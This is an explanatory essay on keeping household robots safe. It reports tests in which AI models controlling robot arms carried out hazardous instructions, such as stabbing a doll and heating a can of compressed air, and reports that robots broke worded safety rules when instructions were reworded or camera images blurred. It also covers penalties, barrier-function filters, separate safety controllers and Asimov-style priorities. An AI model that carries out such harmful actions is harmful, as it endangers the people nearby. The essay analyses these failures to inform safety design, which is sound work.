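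Chatbots also have to judge context, so the contrast with robots is a little overdrawn. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine may come from a worried parent or from someone planning to poison a relative. A robot has the advantage of a camera, but the results from ASIMOV-2.0 suggest that models recognise danger less reliably in images than in text. A robot also can't undo the harm if it misjudges a situation and pours boiling water on someone.

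Robocurve, an independent evaluation firm, published some evidence for the argument in September 2026. In its RoboHarm test, three models controlled the same pair of robot arms and received five plainly hazardous instructions, 20 times each. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll, heating a can of compressed air and pushing a screwdriver into a toaster. A harmless object was always on the table as an alternative (ČT24, *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*). *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals on safety grounds across the 300 trials.

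Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made 20 of those refusals, all in the doll task. It heated the can in 16 of 20 trials, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stabbed the doll 17 times and completed 60 of its 100 tasks. Digital Trends counts two safety refusals by Astra, but Leong's *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (2026) counts none. The third model, MolmoAct2, completed only six tasks. It can't answer in words, so nobody can tell whether it ever refused. Many of the other failures came from clumsiness, which will protect people less as robots improve.

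RoboHarm used only one wording per instruction, and stabbing a doll hurts nobody, so Astra may have recognised the doll as a doll. The can is more convincing evidence, because it could explode no matter what else is on the table. Fable's results also fit the argument from Penn and its partners, because Fable refused the instruction that looked violent but carried out others that were dangerous because of an object's properties. Leong reports Robocurve co-founder Jay Chooi as saying that these models consistently refuse harmful requests in a chat window. If so, some of what they learned about refusing didn't carry over to controlling an arm.

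Robey and colleagues recommend clearer constitutions, safety checks at several stages of the system and training on data about safe and unsafe actions. Fazl Barez, a co-author, puts more weight on protection outside the model. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) calls for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. These zones would prevent a blow to the face, but if they applied to everyone, they would also stop the robot from handing anyone a cup of tea.

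### Is a rule in words hardwired?

A designer can make the text of a constitution as fixed as a need has to be by storing it where neither the user nor the robot can edit it, but the behaviour it produces is much less fixed because the model has to interpret the text in each new situation.

In Baldassarre and colleagues' framework, every situation the rule forbids would have a utility of −1. The designer writes the battery's utility function directly, and the same charge reading always gives the same result. When the designer writes a rule in words instead, the model computes the utility, and its output can change with the camera image, the rest of the prompt or an update to the model.

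Researchers have got robots to break such rules with suitably worded instructions. The camera image can matter as much as the wording. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports, second-hand, that robots in Robocurve's tests crossed the accepted risk threshold in 27% of cases, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. A greasy lens in a kitchen could have a similar effect.

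Every need arguably depends on fallible measurements, including the need to recharge, since the battery's charge estimate drifts. But an engineer can measure that drift beforehand and set a margin for it, and nobody can change the reading by rephrasing a request. No comparable margin exists for how a model will interpret "dangerous".

Designers can also train the rule into the model, so that it no longer depends on text in the prompt. But nobody can then read the rule or easily correct it, and later training may weaken it, so it isn't fully hardwired. Parada reports that developers can adapt a smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Such an adaptation might leave the model's caution around toddlers intact, but the designer would have to retest the model to find out.

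The best argument for writing rules in words is that they cover cases no engineer listed. A kitchen with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs, without counting differences in who is in the room or what is hot. An engineer might remember to forbid putting a pan on a plastic cloth but forget about a candle under a paper lampshade. One sentence about keeping heat away from things that melt or burn covers both. Sermanet and colleagues add that people can read a constitution, argue about it and adapt it to local laws and customs, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network.

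This defence works for harms that nobody can measure directly, because the alternative is usually no protection at all. But a rule in words can cover the lampshade only because the model interprets the rule, and relying on that interpretation also makes the rule unreliable. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* accordingly treats semantic safety as one of several imperfect layers, alongside physical and operational safeguards.

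Designers can sometimes replace part of the interpretation with a simpler rule. For the bread knife, they could program the gripper never to release a blade within anyone's reach, and have the robot put the knife on the worktop for an adult to pick up. The robot would still have to detect the knife and the person, and keep children's hands away from the worktop, but it would no longer have to judge whether the person reaching for the knife was old enough to have it.

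## Enforcing safety while a learned policy acts

To make a robot follow a rule such as never releasing a blade within anyone's reach, its designer can subtract a penalty from the reward during training, or train the policy under a limit on how much harm it may do on average. Both methods shape the policy only during training. While the robot works, a *safety filter* can check each action the policy proposes and change any that would break a limit. A separate controller that plays no part in the tidying can also stop the robot.

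| Where the need sits | What goes in | What comes out | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | A cost for each unsafe event, and a weight | A policy that trades harm against progress | Nothing |
| Constraint during training | The same costs, and a budget for their average | A policy whose average cost is close to the budget | At best, an average over situations like those in training |
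| Safety filter | The proposed action, sensor readings and a model of how the robot moves | The same action, or the nearest one within the limit | That the robot stays within the limit, if the model and the readings are right |
| Separate safety-rated controller | Signals from its own sensors and stop buttons | Permission to move, or a stop | A maximum rate at which the stop function fails |

### Penalties and budgets

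Suppose the household robot earns 1 point per dish and loses 10 points whenever it bumps into someone. If it takes a shortcut behind the person making tea, it has a 1 in 20 chance of bumping into them, so it loses half a point on average. If the shortcut saves enough time to put away one more dish, the policy will learn to take it. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the robot might do best by staying in the corner. A good penalty may be somewhere in between, but the designer has to find it by trial and error, and it changes whenever the value of a dish changes.

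In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer instead states how much harm is acceptable and lets the training process find the weight. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists methods of this kind going back to 2017. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ the safety cost and $d$ the budget, the policy $\pi$ should solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

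The usual method multiplies the cost by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the reward. After each round of training, it compares the average cost $\bar c$ with the budget and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar c - d)\big)$$

If the budget is 0.1 bumps per afternoon, the policy averages 0.3 and the step size $\eta$ is 10, the penalty weight rises by $10 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 2$. The next round therefore penalizes each bump more heavily. This is still a penalty, but its weight adjusts automatically to how far the policy is from the budget.

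The budget limits only the average number of bumps. A policy that averages 0.1 bumps per afternoon might bump someone once every ten afternoons, or ten times on one afternoon in a hundred. Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve this, because if every useful policy has some small chance of a bump, the weight keeps rising until the robot stops doing anything useful.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a 2025 method that applied constrained training to vision-language-action models. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) compared SafeVLA with their own method and with ordinary training. The table below gives their results for four simulated tasks, with 200 test episodes each, and leaves out a fifth task that used a much simpler model car. Each cell gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without any violations, followed by the average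 safety cost per episode.

| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot crossing a cluttered room | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Home robot driving to a target | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.8 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Home robot fetching an object | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 9.0 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.5 |

Constrained training clearly helps, and the newer method helps more, but even the better-trained arm failed to reach its goal cleanly in more than half of its attempts. Tayal and Nambi claim an average cost reduction of 57% compared with SafeVLA, but the reductions in their own results, including the model car, average about 47%.

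Their method differs from SafeVLA in how it looks ahead. Each situation $s$ has a safety margin $\ell$, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. A second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate

$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma^t \ell(s_t)$$

$V$ is the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it behaves as safely as it can from now on. A robot driving too fast towards a worktop has a positive margin until it hits, but its $V$ turns negative as soon as it can no longer brake in time. Where the critic's estimate of $V$ is well above zero, the policy learns from the task reward alone. Elsewhere it learns only to get back to safety. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic as an ordinary penalty in the cluttered room, clean successes fell from 54% to 33% and the average cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

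The margins come from a vision-language model that scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. People only need to say whether anything unsafe happened in each episode. The scores may be a weak point, given how badly models judged danger from video in the ASIMOV-2.0 tests. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the scores with a plain collision signal, the arm's share of clean successes roughly halved, but its safety cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2. In the cluttered room, the cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8. They present this as favouring the scores, since the robots got more done with them. But the collision signal might be the better choice for a need that is supposed to come before the robot's missions.

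All these averages also depend on what the robot saw in training. When the researchers changed the colours and lighting of the cluttered room, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7. Real kitchens differ in the same ways, and nobody has yet tried ShieldVLA on a physical robot.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy on video that a model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to learn through real collisions. This is much safer for bystanders, but the policy can learn only about the collisions that the model predicts correctly.

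### Checking each action

*VLSA* (2025) argues that retraining a large model is expensive and usually still treats safety as something to trade off. It proposes a layer that plugs into an existing model and enforces limits while the robot runs. *SafeLoop* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged and backs the robot out of movements that look risky. Across 24 simulated tasks, it reduced the share of runs with hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7% for one widely used model, and task success changed slightly.

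A *control barrier function* gives a filter of this kind a mathematical guarantee. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. The designer writes a function $h$ of the robot's situation that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, $h$ is zero and may not fall at all, so the robot can't cross.

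Suppose the household robot must stay at least 0.4 m from the person making tea. (The real minimum would come from the separation calculation for this robot.) Then $h$ is the distance minus 0.4, and with $\alpha$ at 1 per second:

- at 1.0 m, $h$ is 0.6 and the robot may approach at up to 0.6 m/s
- at 0.7 m, it may approach at up to 0.3 m/s
- at 0.4 m, it may not approach at all.

If the policy keeps proposing full speed, the remaining gap halves about every 0.7 seconds and never quite closes.

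Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one nearest to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{policy}}$:

$$u = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Suppose the robot is 1.0 m from a person and the policy proposes moving towards her at 0.8 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can still go round her. It would not have changed a proposed approach speed of 0.5 m/s.

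The mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system stays inside a region if $h$ never falls at the region's edge. Some later methods required that $h$ never fall anywhere, which would stop a robot from coming any closer to a person even from across the room. The condition with $\alpha$ lets $h$ fall when the robot is away from the edge and keeps Nagumo's guarantee. If a nudge leaves the robot too close, at 0.35 m, $h$ is −0.05 and the condition makes the robot back away at 0.05 m/s or more.

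Ames and colleagues report a test on a rebuilt Segway, which falls over unless its motors keep balancing it. The tilt limit was 15 degrees either way. The researchers built $h$ from the combinations of speed, tilt and rate of tilt that the motors could recover from, rather than from tilt alone, because a Segway within the limit may already be falling too fast for its motors to catch it. When they commanded tilts beyond the limit, the Segway stayed within it only with the filter on. When they kicked it, it stayed up with the filter on and fell over with the filter off. The filter took 0.4 milliseconds per decision on a small onboard computer, which is fast enough for a household robot.

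### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation for the kitchen assumed the person was standing still. If she walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, her movement uses up most of the allowance at 1.0 m, and the robot may approach at only 0.1 m/s. At 0.8 m it has to back away at 0.1 m/s. If a fridge blocks its way, the robot has no allowed action and the guarantee no longer holds.

The robot also has to be able to brake as hard as the filter requires. A robot slowing down along the limit decelerates at $\alpha$ times its speed. The arm described earlier stops from 0.5 m/s in 0.3 s, a deceleration of about 1.7 m/s², so at that speed $\alpha$ can't exceed about 3.3 per second. If a designer chose 5 to let the robot work closer to people at full speed, the filter would command braking that the arm can't achieve. Arms whose motors control force rather than speed need a further condition on how fast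 $\dot h$ changes, since the filter can't alter their speed instantly.

A few centimetres of error in the model or the sensors may be tolerable. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to robots that don't move quite as their model predicts. A designer can also add the sensor's error to the 0.4 m. But the filter, like separation monitoring, can't protect a person the camera misses.

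A filter also protects only against what its barrier function measures. If the function measures only distance, the filter won't stop a robot from putting a hot pan on a plastic cloth. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites recent work that applies barrier functions to vision-language-action models, including for semantic constraints. Such a filter can't guarantee the cloth's safety unless some part of the system first recognises that it is plastic.

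### A barrier for the battery

The same method can keep a robot from running flat. Ames and colleagues define

$$h = E - E_{\min} - \rho(p)$$

where $E$ is the energy in the battery, $E_{\min}$ a reserve and $\rho(p)$ the energy needed to reach a charger from position $p$. The value of $h$ is the energy the robot can spare. It reaches zero exactly when the departure rule for the battery would send the robot home.

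With the earlier figures, the household robot keeps 5 Wh in reserve, draws 40 W and allows 0.044 Wh for each metre of the way back, twice what the direct route uses. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 per second. Once the spare energy falls to 3.3 Wh, the robot may still drive away from the charger at its normal 0.5 m/s, but no faster. At 1.1 Wh it may work where it is or move closer to the charger, but not go further away. At zero it has to head for the charger at 0.25 m/s or more. The filter brings the robot home gradually, whereas the departure rule made it abandon its task at once.

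The barrier doesn't make the robot stay and charge, so *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (2019) combines it with a second function that raises the battery level towards a target while the robot recharges. The paper reports tests in simulation and on a team of ground robots.

Ames and colleagues describe a similar trial, in which six small robots had to watch an area for much longer than one battery charge would last. Two other robots drove around as obstacles. The controller required each of the six to keep enough charge and avoid collisions, but let them watch the area less well when necessary. The robots recharged in turn and kept the area covered. Their batteries were simulated, so the trial gives little evidence about what happens when the charge estimate is wrong.

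In a house, $\rho$ is hard to estimate because the straight-line distance to a charger in the next room ignores the wall. In *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023) calculated the energy needed along a path planner's proposed route, and tested the method on real robots that built their own maps. This accounts for walls, and the planner can find a new route when someone leaves a pushchair in the hall. But if the new route is much longer, $h$ may suddenly drop below zero, and no filter can supply the missing energy.

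### A separate controller

A filter often runs on the same computer as the policy and may use the same camera, so one fault can disable both. Factories therefore add a safety controller with its own sensors and wiring. A typical one receives signals from a laser scanner and a stop button, and either permits movement or cuts power to the motors. It has no learned components, and the policy cannot change it.

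ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades the reliability of each safety function from a to e. At Performance Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, the function may fail dangerously between once in ten million hours and once in a million. For a single robot running continuously, even the higher rate means one failure in about 114 years. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 household robots, each working ten hours a day, could have one such failure a day, because together they would run for a million hours daily. Most failures would hurt nobody, since a person would also have to be in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

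Mantis Robotics (2026) says that all 47 safety functions of its MR-1 industrial arm are certified to Performance Level d. They include a system that slows the arm when it detects nearby objects. Otherwise, the arm can move at up to 10 m/s without a fence. If the claim holds up in use, the arm could be both fast and safe.

Some companies want the safety controller to use more information. Nvidia announced a safety system for humanoids, and in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Amit Goel, the company's senior director of robotics and edge-AI ecosystem, says the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to exchange information often. This could prevent many needless stops, but any message that lets the policy cancel a stop could also pass the policy's mistakes to the safety controller. The controller should therefore still stop for a shape on the floor even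 if the policy classifies it as a coat.

### When stopping is the dangerous thing to do

A safety controller puts the machine in its *safe state*, the condition the designer wants it in when something goes wrong. For an arm bolted to a factory floor, that usually means standing still without power. The safe state is less clear for the household robot. If its arm has pinned someone against the worktop, freezing will keep the person trapped, and if the arm is holding a pot of soup, letting it go limp will spill the soup.

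Stopping the robot is not always best, even in simulation. *SafeLoop* compared its approach with one that halted the robot when a detector signalled trouble. Halting led to slightly fewer hazards involving the robot's body (4.7% of runs, against 5.2% with *SafeLoop*'s approach), but more involving objects (10.7% against 6.8%).

A legged robot falls over when it loses power. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint. An 80 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor releases about 700 joules if it falls flat, while the 10 kg arm carries about 2 joules at 0.63 m/s, its highest permitted speed in open space. The German company Neura Robotics told Mint that after a fault, its 176-pound humanoid will first try to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapse onto itself. That is a more sensible safe state than cutting the power, but it relies on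 working motors, sensors and software when one of them has just failed.

A fallback can also do harm when it works as programmed. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7 mph, according to the order California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued three weeks later suspending Cruise's driverless permits.

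Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their January 2024 report explains that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. Cruise's recall notice to the US road safety regulator, which covered 950 cars, describes the same fault, in which a car could pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that such a crash with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and said that a car with the new software would have remained stationary.

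Pulling over after a minor collision is reasonable, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a danger. The mistake was to let a single classification decide between pulling over and staying put when one error could do far more harm than the other. Staying put by mistake would have blocked some traffic. The equivalent in a kitchen would be a robot that bumps into something it can't identify and drives over a toddler's hand while returning to its dock as programmed. It would be better for the robot to release any pressure, stay where it is and call for help, and drive off only once it has positive evidence that the floor around its wheels is clear.

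### Rules for robots that balance

Existing standards leave a gap for legged robots. According to a proposal published by the British standards institute BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", legged or wheeled, that could become unstable without power. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, the project was approved in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, at which national bodies comment on the text. DIN lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt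 it as a European standard.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO lists household robots as outside the draft's scope and refers their makers to standards such as ISO 13482. A company that sells a humanoid for home use before 2028 will therefore have no dedicated standard for what the robot should do when its power fails, and may not have one afterwards.

China has moved faster on humanoids in general. Its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to a Beijing Daily (北京日报) interview with one of the drafters, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A speed limit makes a collision with a walking robot less severe but does little to reduce the harm from a fall, because nearly all the energy of a fall comes from the robot's weight and height.

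### European law on safety functions that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety systems that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The requirement covers both safety components and machines with such systems built in, and their makers can't declare that they comply until the assessment is done.

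The regulation also limits what such a machine may learn. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep each record for a year. These requirements come close to a legal definition of a hardwired need, since learning may change much about the robot but not the limits of its safety functions.

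A policy that only decides where the plates go falls outside these provisions because it performs no safety function. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learning out of the safety system and use a conventional controller there, which is also easier to test. A network that detects people so that the robot can slow down is harder to classify. It performs a safety function, but if the manufacturer trains it once and then freezes it, it is debatable whether its behaviour is "self-evolving".

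The regulation may not cover the household robot at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already come under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and nobody wrote that exclusion for a 60 kg robot that can pick up a knife.

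## Deciding which need or mission comes first

A safety filter or a separate controller puts one need above all the others, because the policy can't override it. The designer still has to set the limit, which means deciding how much risk to people is acceptable to get a kitchen tidied. The robot also has to choose among the actions the limit allows, such as charging, tidying or waiting for the person making tea to move.

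In a *weighted sum*, the designer gives each need and mission a weight, and the robot picks the action that improves the weighted total most. Suppose the household robot's battery is at 0.2, which is 0.1 below its set point, and its drive to tidy is 0.7. If the battery has a weight of 5 and tidying a weight of 1, charging to the set point would improve the total by 0.5 and tidying would improve it by 0.7, so the robot tidies. Once the battery is more than 0.14 below its set point, the robot charges instead.

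In a *hard hierarchy*, the designer ranks the needs and missions, and a lower one has no influence until the robot has satisfied those above it. If the battery ranks first, the robot charges whenever its charge level is below 0.3, even if only one plate is left to put away.

Baldassarre and colleagues allow for both a hard hierarchy of needs and missions and softer trade-offs between them. For the softer trade-offs, they combine the needs and missions into one space, where each combination of battery level, tidiness and so on has a single utility.

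*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), a paper on explaining the outputs of machine learning systems, notes that people generally find it much easier to rank objectives than to give them exact weights. But only two of the paper's four objectives had a natural order. In the kitchen example, most people would similarly put the person's safety above the dishes, but whether charging the battery comes before the dishes may depend on when the guests arrive.

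### What a weighted sum accepts

Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and hurting someone costs 10. An act that finishes the task but has a chance $p$ of hurting someone is worth $1 - 10p$ on average. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the robot accepts any act with less than a 10% chance of harm. For a task worth $T$ and a penalty of $H$, it accepts the act when

$$p < \frac{T}{H}$$

If the user marks the task as important and its value rises to 5 points, the robot accepts any chance of harm below 50%, even though the penalty for harm is unchanged. At 10 points, it accepts any chance of harm below 100%.

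In Baldassarre and colleagues' scenario, the user chose the same penalty of 10 points for visiting someone at night, and a reward of 1 point for a daytime visit. A robot unsure whether night had begun would still visit if it estimated the chance that it had at less than about 9%. That risk may be acceptable for a badly timed visit, but not for breaking a finger.

The designer could raise the penalty to a million points, so that a 1-point task justifies only a one-in-a-million chance of harm. However, *LPPG-RL* (2025), which presents a method for learning under strict priorities, points out that designers have to set such extreme weights by hand, with no guarantee that the higher priority will hold. A huge penalty also magnifies small errors in the robot's estimate of the risk. An error of one in 100,000 changes the score for an act by 10 points, which is more than the difference between putting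 away one dish and putting away five.

A finite penalty for harm, however large, cannot make a robot put safety strictly first. With a penalty of $H$, a 1-point task becomes acceptable whenever the chance of harm is below $1/H$. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the strict priority as an axiom called "Safety First", under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe option. To follow this axiom, the robot needs two numbers for each option, one for safety and one for everything else, and it compares the second only when the first is equal. This ordering is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries also order words by the first letter that differs.

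### Asimov's three laws

The best-known hierarchy comes from Asimov's fiction. His first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, to let a person come to harm. The second requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

Under this order, a robot must refuse to hurt someone even when told to, and must go into danger if a person orders it to. If someone tells the household robot to keep tidying when its battery is almost empty, it has to tidy until the battery runs out. A designer who ranks charging above the user's missions has reversed the second and third laws. That usually serves the user better when the need is charging, because the robot can finish tidying afterwards, but an order to shut down is a harder case.

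The first law forbids a robot from letting a person come to harm through inaction. Read strictly, this clause would require a robot to take the knife from a person chopping onions, because she might cut herself. If she ordered the robot to give the knife back, it would have to refuse, because her safety outranks her orders. To avoid this, a designer would have to limit the robot's duty to serious and likely harm, or drop the clause and accept that the robot might not stop someone from walking into an open cellar.

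The laws also don't settle conflicts between duties of the same rank. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, give the case of two people in danger when the robot can save only one. Similarly, the second law doesn't settle whose order the robot should follow if a parent and a toddler give opposite orders.

Bremner and colleagues used the laws anyway, as a simple ethical code for testing their method. They wrote the code as explicit logical rules and formally verified that the robot's decision module followed it. A ranking written this way has an advantage over learned weights because an engineer can check every decision the rules allow. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof can't show that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, only that it acts for the right reasons. An engineer could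 prove that the household robot never prioritizes the dishes over the safety of a person it has detected, but the proof wouldn't protect someone the robot failed to detect behind the dishwasher door.

### How much risk to tolerate

Suppose the household robot has a 1 in 100 million chance of hurting someone in the next minute if it stays on its charger, and a 1 in 10 million chance if it tidies. Both risks are tiny, but if any reduction in risk outranks every task, the robot will stay on its charger however much tidying there is to do.

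In Shakerinava and colleagues' illustration, an agent gives up a large reward whenever another route is safer, and goes for the reward when both routes are equally safe. A robot working in a kitchen would almost never estimate the risks of two actions as exactly equal, so its mission would almost never affect which one it chose.

The designer must therefore choose a tolerated level of risk. They can treat the need as satisfied when risk is below a fixed limit, or allow some slack around the safest option. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) takes the second approach. Its method finds the best achievable value for the first objective, keeps every action whose value is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it, and uses the next objective to choose among those actions.

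The two approaches differ in an emergency. If the robot is already toppling and every possible movement has at least a 20% chance of hurting someone, a fixed limit of one in a million rules out all of them, so the robot can't use it to choose. With the slack rule, the robot can still pick a movement close to the safest. A robot could use the fixed limit in ordinary work and switch to minimising harm when no action meets it.

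Small tolerances also add up. If the robot takes 10,000 actions a day, each with the maximum allowed one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone, it will hurt someone about once every 100 days. Reducing that to once in 10,000 years would require a tolerance of about 1 in 37 billion per action, which is far too small for a robot to estimate. It is more practical to set a limit on something measurable, such as the contact speed of 0.28 m/s, and have people work out the remaining risk beforehand.

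A hard limit alone doesn't make a robot any gentler than the limit requires. The robot would move at the full 0.28 m/s beside someone's hand to save half a second. The designer can fix this by adding a weighted penalty for risk below the limit. The robot then slows down when it has time to spare, and the hard limit still holds however valuable the task becomes.

### Priorities that change

Baldassarre and colleagues suggest raising the priority of safety around children or animals without changing the utility function for each need. In the weighted sum above, making the penalty ten times larger when a toddler is present would lower the accepted chance of harm from 10% to 1%.

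This helps only if the robot detects the toddler. A careful designer would have the robot assume by default that a small child might be present, and relax its precautions only when it has good evidence that everyone nearby is an adult. The robot would waste some time in homes without children, but failing to detect a child would no longer make it less careful.

Baldassarre and colleagues also describe a robot that chooses among its needs and missions at random, with better odds for those that have a higher priority at the time. The usual formula, called *softmax*, gives option $i$ with priority $d_i$ the probability

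$$P_i = \frac{e^{d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the robot favour the top option more strongly. Some randomness can be useful for missions, because it stops one large job from crowding out all the small ones. It is a poor way to protect people. If getting clear of someone has a priority of 1.0, tidying has 0.7 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the robot puts tidying first 4.7% of the time. If it chooses once a second, that is nearly three times a minute. The random choice should therefore cover only actions that have already passed the safety limits.

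In the same scheme, priorities can depend on the robot's estimated chance of success. It makes sense for a robot to stop trying to reach a charger behind a locked door. But if it underestimates its chance of catching a falling child, it will go back to washing dishes instead of trying to catch the child.

### A robot that had to rescue others

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a two-level hierarchy on small wheeled robots. One robot, called A after Asimov, had to reach a goal without driving into a "hole", a 60 cm square marked out in software. Another robot, H, stood in for a person who couldn't see the hole. Every half second, a simulator predicted how each of about 30 possible actions by A would affect both robots over the next ten seconds.

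Their example has only four actions and rates danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right, colliding with the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person, and considers its own safety only when she is equally safe whatever it does. Here, it collides with her to keep her out of the hole. A weighted sum with equal weights would give the same answer, since the collision has the lowest total, 8. But if A's own safety counted twice as much as hers, the collision would score 12 and standing still 10, so A would let her fall. The hierarchy gives the right answer without anyone having to find the right weight.

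In the experiments, A avoided the hole every time when it was alone, and it headed off H in every run with one robot to save. The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once. Over 33 runs, A saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's account (2014), also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

A had time to save at least one robot. In the failed runs, it often started towards one, turned towards the other and ran out of time. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Winfield explains that A could change its decision every half second. In the runs where it saved a robot, small differences in timing often meant that it detected one robot's danger first and set off towards it.

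The researchers had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. That is a fair reason not to decide whether a child comes before an adult, but breaking a tie doesn't require an ethical theory. If A had picked one robot at random and stuck with it, it would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run. In a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, which a reader quoted under Winfield's account, a robot facing two equal harms also chooses at random and doesn't reconsider.

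The trials are good evidence that a simple ranking can produce a rescue, and that it can fail badly when two claims have the same rank. They are weaker evidence about real kitchens, because an overhead tracking system supplied the positions, the simulator ran on a laptop, and the researchers had told A where the hole was. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were yet in use in the real world.

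Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tested all three of Asimov's laws on humanoid NAO robots, with one again standing in for the person. They used the same code in four experiments and plotted five trials of each:

- With no orders and nobody in danger, the robot avoided a dangerous spot.
- When ordered to go to the dangerous spot, it went.
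- When the "person" walked towards danger, it stepped in, although this took it closer to the danger itself.
- When it had an order to go elsewhere, it stopped the "person" first and then carried out the order.

This hierarchy tolerated some risk to the person. The robot scored the person's safety between 0 and 1, with higher scores farther from the danger. At 0.75 or below, it considered only the person's safety. Above that, it considered its orders and its own safety. With the researchers' settings, the score passed 0.75 about 36 cm from the dangerous spot. They chose the shape of the curve arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. That is fine for a demonstration, but someone would have to justify the 36 cm in a product.

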